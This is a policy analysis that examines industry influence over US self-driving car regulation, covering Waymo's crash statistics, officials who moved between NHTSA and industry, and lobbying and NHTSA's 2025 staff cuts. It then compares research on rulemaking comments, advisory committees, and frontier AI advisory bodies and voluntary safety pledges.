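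They should also report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one automated fleet drives 1 million miles per crash where human drivers in the same area drive 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where human drivers drive 250,000. Both fleets drive 250,000 more miles per crash than the humans, but the first has reduced crashes by 25% and the second by 50%.

Several of the recommendations restrict what companies can claim. Researchers should err toward underestimating the safety of automated driving when they cannot remove a bias, should not infer fewer deaths from a study of injuries, and should not apply one manufacturer's results to another. The checklist also discounts two earlier studies as evidence about driverless vehicles because they mixed miles driven with and without a human behind the wheel. One was by Missy Cummings, a frequent critic of the industry, and the other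 was by researchers at Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, including two of the checklist's authors.

The checklist is a good example of industry expertise improving public knowledge, because anyone can read its reasoning and use it against Waymo. Its authors included Carol Flannagan, the University of Michigan researcher who told DOT that data reporting should be mandatory, so the companies had not picked only allies. But the checklist covers comparing crash rates after launch, and it offers little help in deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough to launch or what to do when a company publishes no mileage. Waymo says the checklist is being developed into an international standard, which would make it more important for regulators to have their own specialists who can question it.

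### What Waymo's crash figures show

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), all at Waymo, wrote the early study of the company's first 7.14 million driverless miles. Its rate of 0.41 injury crashes per million miles works out at only about three crashes. The latest comparison covers 38 times the distance:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
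|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's vehicles were in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo's count includes crashes that other drivers caused and injuries to people outside its vehicles.

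Outsiders can check a good deal of this. Waymo publishes its mileage by area and the identification number of each crash report it sent to NHTSA, so researchers can look up the reports and redo the calculations. They have to trust Waymo on the mileage. But Waymo would have to have overstated its miles more than fivefold for its injury rate to match the human benchmark, and an overstatement that large would be hard to hide.

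The human benchmark is easier to dispute, because it depends on choices by Waymo's researchers. They assume that 32% of human injury crashes never reach police records. Without that assumption, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. They also give more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most. An earlier analysis found that in San Francisco, this weighting raised the expected human crash rate more than 30% above the county average once the commercial service began. That is a large adjustment, but not nearly large enough to explain an 82% difference.

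The human benchmark varies far more between cities than Waymo's own injury crash rate does. Waymo's rate runs from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate runs from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The percentages for individual cities may therefore reflect the local benchmark as much as the robotaxis' performance.

The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so beating it is a fairly modest standard. Swiss Re accounted for the old cars by using insurance data to compare Waymo's vehicles with newer vehicles driven by humans. It found that Waymo's had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. Waymo took part in that study too, but Swiss Re has a reason to get the answer right because insurers lose money when they misjudge risk.

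Waymo is more careful in its methods notes than in its publicity. In September, it called the data "unequivocal" and announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. The 841 is an estimate of how many fewer injury crashes its vehicles had than the benchmark predicts. The true number could be lower, so "at least" is wrong. In its methods notes, Waymo acknowledges that there is no perfect comparison between human and automated driving.

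Waymo has also made a mistake in the other direction. It says that robotaxis could increase total crashes only if they increased all driving by more than 80%. But if a robotaxi mile carries less than a fifth of the risk of a human mile, robotaxis could drive more than five miles for every human mile they replace before crashes rose. This applies only when they replace human driving. A passenger who would otherwise have taken a bus that was running anyway adds a car to the road and a small risk of a crash. TTAC had asked for research on this kind of change.

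The biggest gap is that no company besides Waymo has published enough data for a similar analysis. Scanlon and his Waymo colleagues noted this in December 2025 and called for peer review, data access for independent researchers and joint studies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks mileage-adjusted comparisons above raw crash reports as evidence, but regulators have only the raw reports for most of the industry.

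### Officials who moved to developers

The same experts often work for the regulator and for the companies at different times. Four careers show how this happens.

David Strickland ran NHTSA from 2010 until the start of 2014, then joined the law firm Venable. He led a coalition that Ford, Google, Lyft, Uber and Volvo founded in 2016. At NHTSA's meeting that December, he spoke against requiring approval before sale. He later became General Motors' vice president for regulatory affairs.

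Mark Rosekind ran NHTSA from the end of 2014 until January 2017. A few months later he joined the robotaxi developer Zoox as head of safety.

Nat Beuse led vehicle safety research at NHTSA. After the Tempe crash, he moved to Uber to run safety for its self-driving division, which Aurora later bought.

Jonathan Morrison was NHTSA's chief counsel in the first Trump administration, then worked at Apple, which had a self-driving car project until 2024. He returned to NHTSA in September 2025 to run the agency.

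Rosekind's record does not fit well with the worry that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. His agency's 2016 policy was far more demanding than the guidance that replaced it. Zoox still hired him, probably because it needed someone who understood what a regulator would want.

Strickland's career is a better example of influence. He knew how NHTSA worked and which arguments would appeal to its staff, and his former position gave his testimony more weight. NHTSA dropped approval before sale in 2017, though his testimony was only one of several possible reasons. Consumer groups could make their case at the same meeting, though they did not have a former head of the agency to make it for them. (Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA under President Carter, did spend decades as a consumer advocate, so the traffic has not all been toward industry.)

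Beuse's move probably made the public safer, because Uber had no safety department at the time of the Tempe crash and badly needed someone with his experience. But NHTSA lost one of its most experienced specialists in automated driving when it most needed them.

Federal law only partly restricts these moves. Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific case they handled, such as an investigation of that company. Senior officials must also wait at least a year before lobbying their old agency. The lifetime ban generally does not cover broad policy, such as guidance for a whole industry, where a former official's advice may be most valuable.

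Morrison's return raises the opposite concern, that an official will see problems the way a former employer did. No public evidence shows that Apple influenced his decisions at NHTSA, and he had worked for the agency before joining Apple. A ban on hiring anyone from industry would exclude many people who understand the technology.

### The dispute over Missy Cummings

NHTSA tried another source of expertise in October 2021, when it appointed Missy Cummings as a senior safety adviser. Cummings, a former ACAT member, had often criticised Tesla's driver assistance. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that her record was "extremely biased against Tesla". Tesla supporters organised a petition against her, and some people sent her threats.

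Her critics' one reasonable objection was to her seat on the board of Veoneer, which made sensors and driver-assistance systems. A financial tie to a supplier is a real conflict of interest, and she gave up the seat. Her published criticism of Tesla was not a conflict, because studying a product and finding it dangerous does not by itself make an expert biased. If NHTSA rejected everyone with a public opinion, it would have very few independent experts left.

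Cummings worked at NHTSA for about a year and then returned to university research. Musk's objection did not stop the appointment, but it may discourage other engineers who have criticised a popular carmaker from joining the agency. They may face similar objections there, and can expect higher pay and little public attention at a company.

### What lobbying spending can show

Companies that lobby the federal government have to report every quarter how much they spent in total, which subjects and bills they lobbied on, and which agencies or chambers of Congress they contacted. They do not have to break down their spending by subject or say which officials they met or what they asked for.

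Total lobbying figures are a poor guide to how much a company spent on self-driving car policy. Google reported spending about $18 million on federal lobbying in 2017, more than any other company, the year the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act. But that total also covered privacy, tax, competition and immigration, and Google's filings do not show how much went to self-driving cars. General Motors' total also includes lobbying on emissions, trade and taxes. A start-up that works only on robotaxis may report a far smaller total and still spend more on lobbying about self-driving cars.

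Federal lobbying reports also leave out lobbying in the states, where General Motors promoted its restrictive bills in 2017. The amounts spent are even less useful for judging results. Companies paid lobbyists for nine years to seek federal preemption and didn't get it, while NHTSA granted several of their requests on crash reporting after an ordinary comment process. Specific requests, such as Google's letter to Michigan legislators, are much better evidence of influence.

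### The 2025 cuts at NHTSA

NHTSA set up a small office for automated driving in 2023. In February 2025 the agency dismissed several of the office's staff as part of federal cuts driven by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting effort that Musk led. Tesla was then preparing to launch a robotaxi service in Austin, and NHTSA was investigating the company's "Full Self-Driving" software after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. Over the following months many more NHTSA employees accepted offers to resign, and the agency lost more than a quarter of its workforce.

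Musk had an obvious conflict of interest, since he was helping to shrink an agency that was investigating his company. It is harder to establish whether he used his position to weaken that agency. The February cuts fell mostly on employees who were new to their jobs and had fewer legal protections. An office less than two years old would have had many such employees, so it could have lost a large share of its staff even if nobody had singled it out. There is no public record of Tesla asking for the dismissals.

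NHTSA also kept investigating Tesla. In October 2025, after Musk had left government, it opened another investigation into reports that Teslas had run red lights and broken other traffic laws with the software on. The investigation covered about 2.9 million vehicles.

The cuts don't prove capture on the four-question test, but they did leave NHTSA more dependent on industry. A regulator with fewer engineers has to accept more of what companies tell it, regardless of who ordered the cuts or why. The cuts also affect the agency's future work, because NHTSA will need specialists to write a national performance standard and review any safety cases it requests from companies.

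### Could regulators have got the same knowledge elsewhere?

Regulators could have required some of the information that companies gave voluntarily. NHTSA could probably have demanded mileage, as it demanded crash reports. Several groups asked it to do so in 2026 and it declined, so its dependence on Waymo's voluntary figures is partly its own choice. Mileage is also easy for companies to supply, since automated vehicles record where they go.

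Universities can do much of the analysis. Researchers at Virginia Tech, for example, have long recorded ordinary people's driving with cameras and sensors, and *Exploring the Potential Safety Impact of Automated Driving Systems Using Naturalistic Data* (2026) uses such data to examine how safe an automated vehicle needs to be. Academics have also used NHTSA's public crash reports to assess robotaxis. But they lack mileage data for most companies, and some depend on companies even for data about human drivers. The University of Michigan published a benchmark for human ride-hailing drivers in 2023, and one of its authors worked for Cruise.

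The NTSB can find out more about a single crash than anyone else outside the company. Its investigators can demand evidence, and in the Tempe case they learned how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian from moment to moment. The NTSB also gets technical help from companies by letting them join an investigation as parties if they follow its rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because Tesla had released information without permission. The party system uses industry's knowledge well because the company explains its technology while the NTSB controls the inquiry and writes the conclusions. But the board investigates only a few road crashes, and only after someone has been hurt or something has gone badly wrong.

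None of these bodies could easily replace developers' knowledge of their own software before launch. An agency with enough engineers could ask for test results, choose some test scenarios itself and have an independent laboratory run them, but it would still need the company's vehicle and help. Regulators can therefore avoid depending on companies to supply mileage data or interpret crash data, though they will have to work with them on system design.

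### Does Waymo's record justify light rules?

These figures give supporters of light regulation a serious argument. If the government had demanded statistical proof of safety before allowing driverless vehicles on the road, Waymo could never have supplied it, and dozens of people might have been seriously injured as a result. Waymo also cites a RAND study that modelled different launch dates and found that releasing vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for nearly perfect ones. The argument is a good reason not to demand certainty, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether a new company's vehicles are even slightly safer than human drivers.

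Waymo's record is not really a test of light rules. About 55% of its driverless miles were in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, under California's permits and reporting requirements. It also did well in Phoenix, where Arizona required much less. Most likely, Waymo is careful and well funded enough to perform well under either system. Rules matter more for less careful companies. Uber tested in Arizona under the same rules as Waymo, and Cruise held the same kinds of permits in California.

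Companies that publish detailed results are likely to have good ones. Waymo gains customers and political support from its figures, while a company with a poor record has a strong incentive to keep its mileage private. If officials relied on the published comparisons, they would be using the industry's best company to judge all the others.

Even Waymo has needed a regulator. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A fleet can have an excellent average safety record and still have a dangerous fault in one situation. Waymo's published comparison would probably not have revealed this fault, because it covers only surface streets, and closed ramps usually lead to freeways. The comparison also combines several generations of software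 and hardware, so hundreds of millions of older miles could hide a fault in the newest version.

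## What do studies across many committees and consultations show about industry influence?

The self-driving record covers one federal agency, a few states and one technology, so it cannot show whether companies did unusually well or badly. Researchers have studied industry influence across hundreds of rules and more than a thousand committee members, which gives a rough idea of what is normal. Most of this work concerns the comment procedure for binding rules. Federal officials seldom used that procedure for self-driving cars, so the comparison is imperfect.

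### Who supplies the evidence?

Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in comments on 40 federal AI dockets, which included proposed rules and requests for information. They collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing the shortest ones, near-identical campaign letters and unreadable files. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. The model performed fairly well on documents they had labelled by hand.

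A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table shows how often other groups cited sources, as a multiple of the business rate, for comments of the same length.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
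| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2 |

(Three of these figures are too uncertain to tell apart from the business rate: research articles for trade associations, and legal sources for government bodies and universities.)

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. That is a fair reading of the table, but Wagner was worried about volume, and holding length constant removes much of its effect. In their model, doubling the length of a comment multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4, which is also the gap between universities and businesses at equal length. A company that wrote twice as much as a university would therefore cite about as many sources.

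Trade associations also represent industry, and they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did. A carmaker can leave the legal argument to its association, so treating the two as separate groups understates how much industry contributes.

Citations are also a poor measure of what a company knows. The researchers left out reports attached to comments, and a company describing its own tests may have nothing to cite. Regulators working on self-driving policy often needed this information most, but a comment that gave NHTSA a fleet's complete mileage could be counted as containing no evidence.

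The study also measured how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. Just 38 commenters accounted for 55% of these self-citations, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities. Self-citation seems to be a habit of particular organisations more than of industry.

### Evidence is not influence

Suppose a university sends an agency a comment with thirty references on how sensors detect pedestrians. A manufacturer sends one paragraph, with no references, warning that it cannot redesign its sensors by the proposed deadline. If the agency's only change is to extend the deadline, only the manufacturer has influenced the rule, even though the university supplied nearly all the evidence.

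To measure influence, researchers have to compare the proposed rule with the final one and work out why they differ. Tran and colleagues could not do this, because many of their dockets have not led to a regulation.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 final rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the content of the rules, while other commenters did not. Business influence was also greater when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. Earlier studies had found little sign of a business advantage.

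NHTSA's 2017 guidance fits this pattern, but officials there may also have agreed with business all along, which weakens it as evidence. Yackee and Yackee's sample of rules was small and is now about 25 years old.

Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) covers far more rules, 854 from 2017 to 2023. Love distinguished between an agency mentioning a comment and changing the binding text in response. According to Fan and Yao's *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), about two-thirds of the mentions came with no change to the text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this because they want a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

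This does not contradict Yackee and Yackee, since businesses could receive most of the empty mentions and still win most of the real changes. But it does mean that how often an agency cites a company is a bad measure of the company's influence. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) has the same problem. It found that the Securities and Exchange Commission cited members of Congress more when their comments were better, but not when the members were more powerful. That is encouraging about what the commission's staff read, but it doesn't show whose requests they granted.

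A commenter's success also depends on what they ask for. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* looked at rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests to change policy succeeded much less often. Agencies answered legal objections in the most detail but rarely changed policy because of them.

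Some commenters may be writing more for a judge than for the agency. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organised interests filed huge comments, apparently "packing the record" for later lawsuits. But Libgober and Rashin, in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, coded 300 comments on 30 rules, mostly from financial regulators, and found mainly information and few threats to involve the courts or Congress. Both findings could be right, because a company can prepare for a lawsuit without threatening one.

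### Agencies change a lot without being asked

Fan and Yao studied what happens between a proposal and a final rule, using 70,075 comments on 36 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings. They broke each rule into single obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to report, and used language models to help extract the obligations and match comments to them.

The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the others. Controversial rules may simply attract more comments and need more revision, so this gap doesn't necessarily show that the EPA was responding to comments. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Most of the revised obligations had received no comments. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference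 to whether the EPA revised it.

These results are a reason for caution about the third question of the capture test, whether industry caused a change. If an agency revises about half of its obligations anyway, a company that asks for several changes will probably get some of them by chance. NHTSA rewrote almost all of its 2016 policy, so a general match between the new text and what companies wanted is weak evidence. A specific match, such as the removal of the one clause that Global Automakers had singled out, is stronger evidence.

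Fan and Yao's study can't show whether businesses do better than other groups, because it sorts commenters into individuals and organisations. A chemical company and an environmental charity count as the same type. Even this division relies on the wording of comment titles, and the share of comments from organisations falls from 28.6% to 14.4% under a stricter method. The sample also over-represents rulemakings that attracted a lot of attention, and it covers only one agency.

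### Lobbying away from the comment file

Wendy Wagner, who developed the idea of information capture, later studied 90 EPA rulemakings on toxic substances with Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of their findings, *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated informal meetings with officials. Groups representing the people the rules protected filed only a few general comments.

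This is consistent with Tran and colleagues' finding, because one study describes who participated most and the other how many sources each group cited for a given length of text. A firm can dominate a rulemaking by commenting more often and writing more, even if it cites few sources. Toxic-substance rules also set technical limits for known industries, while agencies use many AI dockets to ask open questions, which attract universities and campaign groups.

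Meetings are harder to study than written comments. Kimberly Krawiec read both the comments and the agencies' meeting logs for the Volcker rule, which restricts banks' trading for their own profit. A review in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, places her study among a growing number that find a systematic bias toward regulated firms. A study of the 2017 self-driving guidance would also need to cover both comments and meetings, because the comments alone would miss anything companies told officials in private.

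Companies can also lobby the White House, where the Office of Management and Budget reviews important rules before agencies issue them. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when groups lobbied, including when only businesses did, but not when only public interest groups did. The study's statistical model was meant to account for the rules not being a random sample. Its main result concerns whether a rule changed, which is weaker evidence of influence than whether it changed the way the lobbyists wanted.

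*Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Susan Yackee, 2006) examined 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that congressional attention limited interest groups' influence over agencies. That fits the self-driving record fairly well, since companies got more from NHTSA than from Congress.

### Who gets a seat on a committee?

In 2001 the political scientists Steven Balla and John Wright published a study of appointments to the National Drinking Water Advisory Council, which advises the EPA. They argued that Congress can use such committees to keep control of an agency, because the interest groups that were active when Congress wrote the law are also represented when the agency carries it out. On this view, industry's share of the seats partly reflects its strength in the earlier debate over the law.

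*Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2020) used a wider sample and reached a different conclusion. It examined the campaign donations of more than 1,000 randomly selected committee members over 21 years and four administrations. Committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones, even though the law requires balance. Members' views followed the president's party, not the party that controlled the current Congress or the Congress that created the committee.

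Feinstein and Hemel also found that, across 16 cabinet-level agencies, political appointees were more likely to create and convene committees when they disagreed with their own civil servants. An appointee whose staff resist a policy can use a committee as another source of expertise. They describe four such attempts, of which two succeeded, one failed, and one was unresolved in 2020.

This may explain why the first Trump administration ignored ACAT despite its many executives. A Democratic secretary had picked them, and a new administration tends to want its own people. Trump's appointees may also have needed little outside help against NHTSA's staff, although no public record shows how much they and the staff disagreed. The 2025 Advisory Board and the mass dismissals a month later follow the pattern more closely.

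Donations are an imperfect measure because many people never donate, and those who do may have stronger views than their colleagues. Donations also measure party politics rather than industry influence. Two committees of car executives, one donating to Democrats and the other to Republicans, would look like opposites in this study even if both asked for the same rule on crash reporting.

In *Closure and Capture in Federal Advisory Committees*, Karty (2002) compared interest groups' membership of committees with who had authorised each committee and how often it met in private. The "worst offenders" were committees that Congress and an agency had created together, especially some in the departments of agriculture and commerce. If that still holds, writing a committee into law does not by itself protect it from improper influence. But Karty relied on correlations and warned that the findings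 might apply only to the preceding six years, when the number of closed meetings had tripled.

### Do advisers with financial ties vote differently?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers unusually good evidence on industry influence because its advisory panels vote on individual drugs and their members must disclose financial interests.

Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings of the FDA's drug panels between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant disclosed a conflict of interest, but only 1% of members had to stand aside. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made most votes less favourable to the drug, but would not have reversed the majority in any of them.

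In 2014 Genevieve Pham-Kanter published a larger study of 1,379 panel members who voted between 1997 and 2011. Members with no financial ties had about a 52% chance of voting for the company whose drug was under review. The chance was 63% for members with ties to that company alone, and 84% for those who sat on its advisory board. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

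Money may not explain the whole difference. A company is likely to invite experts who already think well of its drug, so some of them would have voted for it anyway. But the contrast between members with one tie and members with several suggests that a financial tie has the most influence when a member has no competing ties.

These results don't easily apply to the self-driving committees, because FDA panellists are supposed to judge evidence independently, whereas the executives on ACAT and TTAC mostly spoke openly for their companies. They are more relevant to members like the seven academics whom DOT appointed to TTAC for their personal expertise. If one of those academics had depended on a single developer for research money, the FDA studies would be a good reason to worry.

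### What 17 AI policy interviews can show

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They held 17 interviews with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Interviewees saw a table of possible channels of influence and said which ones mattered most. The six most common answers were:

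| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shape which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund research or promote sympathetic academics | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
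| Media capture | Influence press coverage that in turn affects policy | 7 |

Only one interviewee mentioned information overload, which is close to the problem Wagner described. Nine were concerned about companies withholding information or choosing what to release. This resembles what happened with self-driving cars, where NHTSA's main problem was too little information about mileage and software.

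Most interviewees were more worried about weak regulation, or none, than about large companies using strict rules to shut out competitors. Only three talked about companies using AI policy to affect competition. The majority's concern was therefore closer to Carpenter and Moss's corrosive capture than to Stigler's account of regulatory capture.

However, most of them did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they describe the influence of AI companies as a growing threat to the rule of law.

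Opinions like these can't measure capture. The counts show in how many interviews a channel came up as important, and a channel can be prominent without changing any policy. Private influence is also easy to underestimate, since an outsider may never hear about a successful phone call. The table of channels may have prompted some answers, and people who read the same news and attend the same events may repeat the same impression. With 17 interviews and no random sample, the difference between 15 mentions and 13 means very little.

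The interviews are still useful for finding cases to investigate. Several interviewees had worked in or around Congress and could describe meetings that leave no public record. A researcher could check one of their examples against drafts and emails, as reporters did with Arizona's governor and Uber.

### Which findings agree, and what they leave open

David Hess's 2020 article on consumer organisations is closer to the subject than any of these datasets. Hess treats self-driving cars as a change led by established companies and considers what role civil society groups can play. A case study can follow particular requests much more closely than a dataset of 854 rules, but it can't show whether the results are typical.

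The larger studies agree that regulated firms usually take part more than other groups, and there is decent evidence that they do best when few others are paying attention. Agencies often respond to a comment without acting on it. Love found that when agencies mentioned comments, they usually left the binding text unchanged, and the Mercatus Center found that agencies rarely changed policy when they answered legal objections in detail. The committee research is consistent with what happened at DOT, where each administration chose its own advisers and ignored or dismissed the ones it inherited.

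Studies disagree about how much businesses gain from comments. Yackee and Yackee found a clear advantage, earlier researchers did not, and Fan and Yao could not show that comments of any kind changed particular obligations within a rulemaking. The studies cover different agencies and periods and define a change differently, so each could be right about its own sample. A modest business advantage is a reasonable starting assumption for self-driving policy, but it is too weak to determine whether businesses influenced the outcome in any single case.

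None of these studies shows whether the public was worse off, which is the fourth question of the capture test. A rule that moves toward business may have become worse, or business may have pointed out a real mistake. Similarly, a panellist with financial ties may vote for a drug that works. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would not have agreed on what to measure. Vehicle safety has a clearer goal, but a researcher would still have to estimate how many people would have been killed or injured under the rule that companies opposed.

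## Does frontier AI policy show the same pattern?

Since 2022, US officials have dealt with frontier AI much as they dealt with self-driving cars, through advisory bodies, voluntary commitments and attempts to override state laws. Companies have taken part each time, and Congress has not passed the national law that several companies want. But California, New York and Illinois now have laws written for the most advanced models, and the main bill in Congress would let federal officials order a company to stop using a dangerous model.

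### Six advisory bodies

| Body | Members | Basis and openness | Output | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security AI Safety and Security Board, 2024 | 22, of whom 13 came from companies | Executive order; private meetings | Voluntary framework for AI in critical infrastructure | The department dismissed the members in January 2025 |
| National AI Advisory Committee, 2022 | 27 at first, about half from industry | Act of Congress; public meetings under FACA | Reports and recommendations from 2023 | Still in the US Code, but it is unclear whether it meets |
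| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, re-established in 2025 | 13 at first, nearly all technology executives, founders or investors | Executive order; FACA applies | Unclear on frontier AI | Serves the current president |
| Consortium of the federal AI standards centre, 2024 | More than 200 organisations at launch | Research agreements outside FACA | Technical advice on testing and guidance | Continued under Trump with new priorities |
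| California's expert working group, 2024 | Three leaders from universities and a think tank | Governor's request; public comments on a draft | Report on frontier AI policy, June 2025 | Finished, and a state law followed |
| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 independent experts | EU AI Act; members publish their interests | Can send regulators formal alerts about risky models | A permanent part of EU enforcement |

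The Homeland Security board looked most like ACAT, with almost the same share of company members. The company members included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Civil rights leaders, researchers, a governor and a mayor also served. Unlike ACAT, the board helped produce a document, a voluntary framework from November 2024 that suggested responsibilities for AI developers, cloud companies and the operators of services such as power grids. Two months later Trump revoked the executive order behind the board (listed as defunct in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*), and the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. Because the board met in private, outsiders cannot tell whether the executives weakened the framework or officials never wanted a stronger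 one.

Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee by law, and it met in public. Its vice chair was a Google executive, and its members included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* still lists the committee in the US Code, but it is unclear whether the committee has done anything since early 2025. The self-driving council in the 2017 House bill would have had the same kind of legal protection. This example suggests that such protection helps a committee stay in existence more than it helps the committee gain influence.

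Trump re-established the science council in January 2025 and named its first members 14 months later. They included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Huang of Nvidia and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. This fits Feinstein and Hemel's finding that presidents fill committees with people who share their politics. "Industry" is also too broad a category here, since a seat for Meta doesn't help Anthropic. The council covers all of science and technology, so its membership is weak evidence about its advice on AI safety.

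The consortium is closer to the SAE committee that wrote the levels of driving automation. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic joined alongside universities and civil society groups to help the government work out how to test models. Whoever designs a test affects which models pass it, so this work could matter more than a council of chief executives. But the government has steered the consortium too. In March 2025, Wired reported that the government had dropped references to AI safety and fairness from new agreements for members and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias". The federal centre that runs the consortium, now named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could also become permanent. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft federal bill from June would write it into law.

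California's working group had the most visible effect on policy, and none of its leaders worked for an AI company. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for its help in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. The group's final report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. About three months later, Newsom signed SB 53, which includes all three.

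That is a much better record than TTAC's, but industry may have influenced the group's work before it began. OpenAI, Meta and Google had opposed SB 1047, and the veto made a similar liability law unlikely whatever the group recommended. One of the group's leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had also publicly opposed the bill and had co-founded an AI company. Many academics and politicians opposed the bill too, so the veto is not proof of capture.

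The EU panel has the strictest membership rule of the six, because its experts must be independent of AI providers. It also has a formal role in enforcement. The European Commission's AI Office can investigate a model if the panel sends an alert about it, whereas none of the US bodies could prompt an investigation this way.

### The 2023 pledges

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and report publicly on what the models could and could not do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. Eight more companies joined that September. Apple joined in July 2024, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and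 Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) called the pledges "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, later scored all 16 companies on whether their public disclosures showed that they had kept the promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

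These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guards its model weights well could score zero because it keeps the details secret, for good reason. But outsiders cannot tell that company apart from one that guards its weights badly.

Self-driving companies were less willing to file voluntary safety self-assessments. The White House probably did better because it approached a few famous companies by name, and people would have noticed a refusal. But in both schemes, no official checked whether a company's statement was good enough, a weakness that Pennsylvania avoided with its test permits.

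### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX now owns, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 pledges, did not sign.

The accord had no deadlines at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent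 board committee to review its compliance.

Some of these promises will change little. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had safety teams. Requiring a safety team could matter more at a company with a weaker safety culture, as it would have at Uber before the Tempe crash.

The outside auditor may be the most important part, since nobody outside the company reviewed most of the self-driving self-assessments. But a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing and that the pledges remain voluntary. An audit could therefore find a serious problem too late to help people who have already used the model.

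The accord is still more specific than the 2023 pledges, because anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. In 2016 NHTSA also planned to make its safety letter mandatory, but the next administration dropped the letter.

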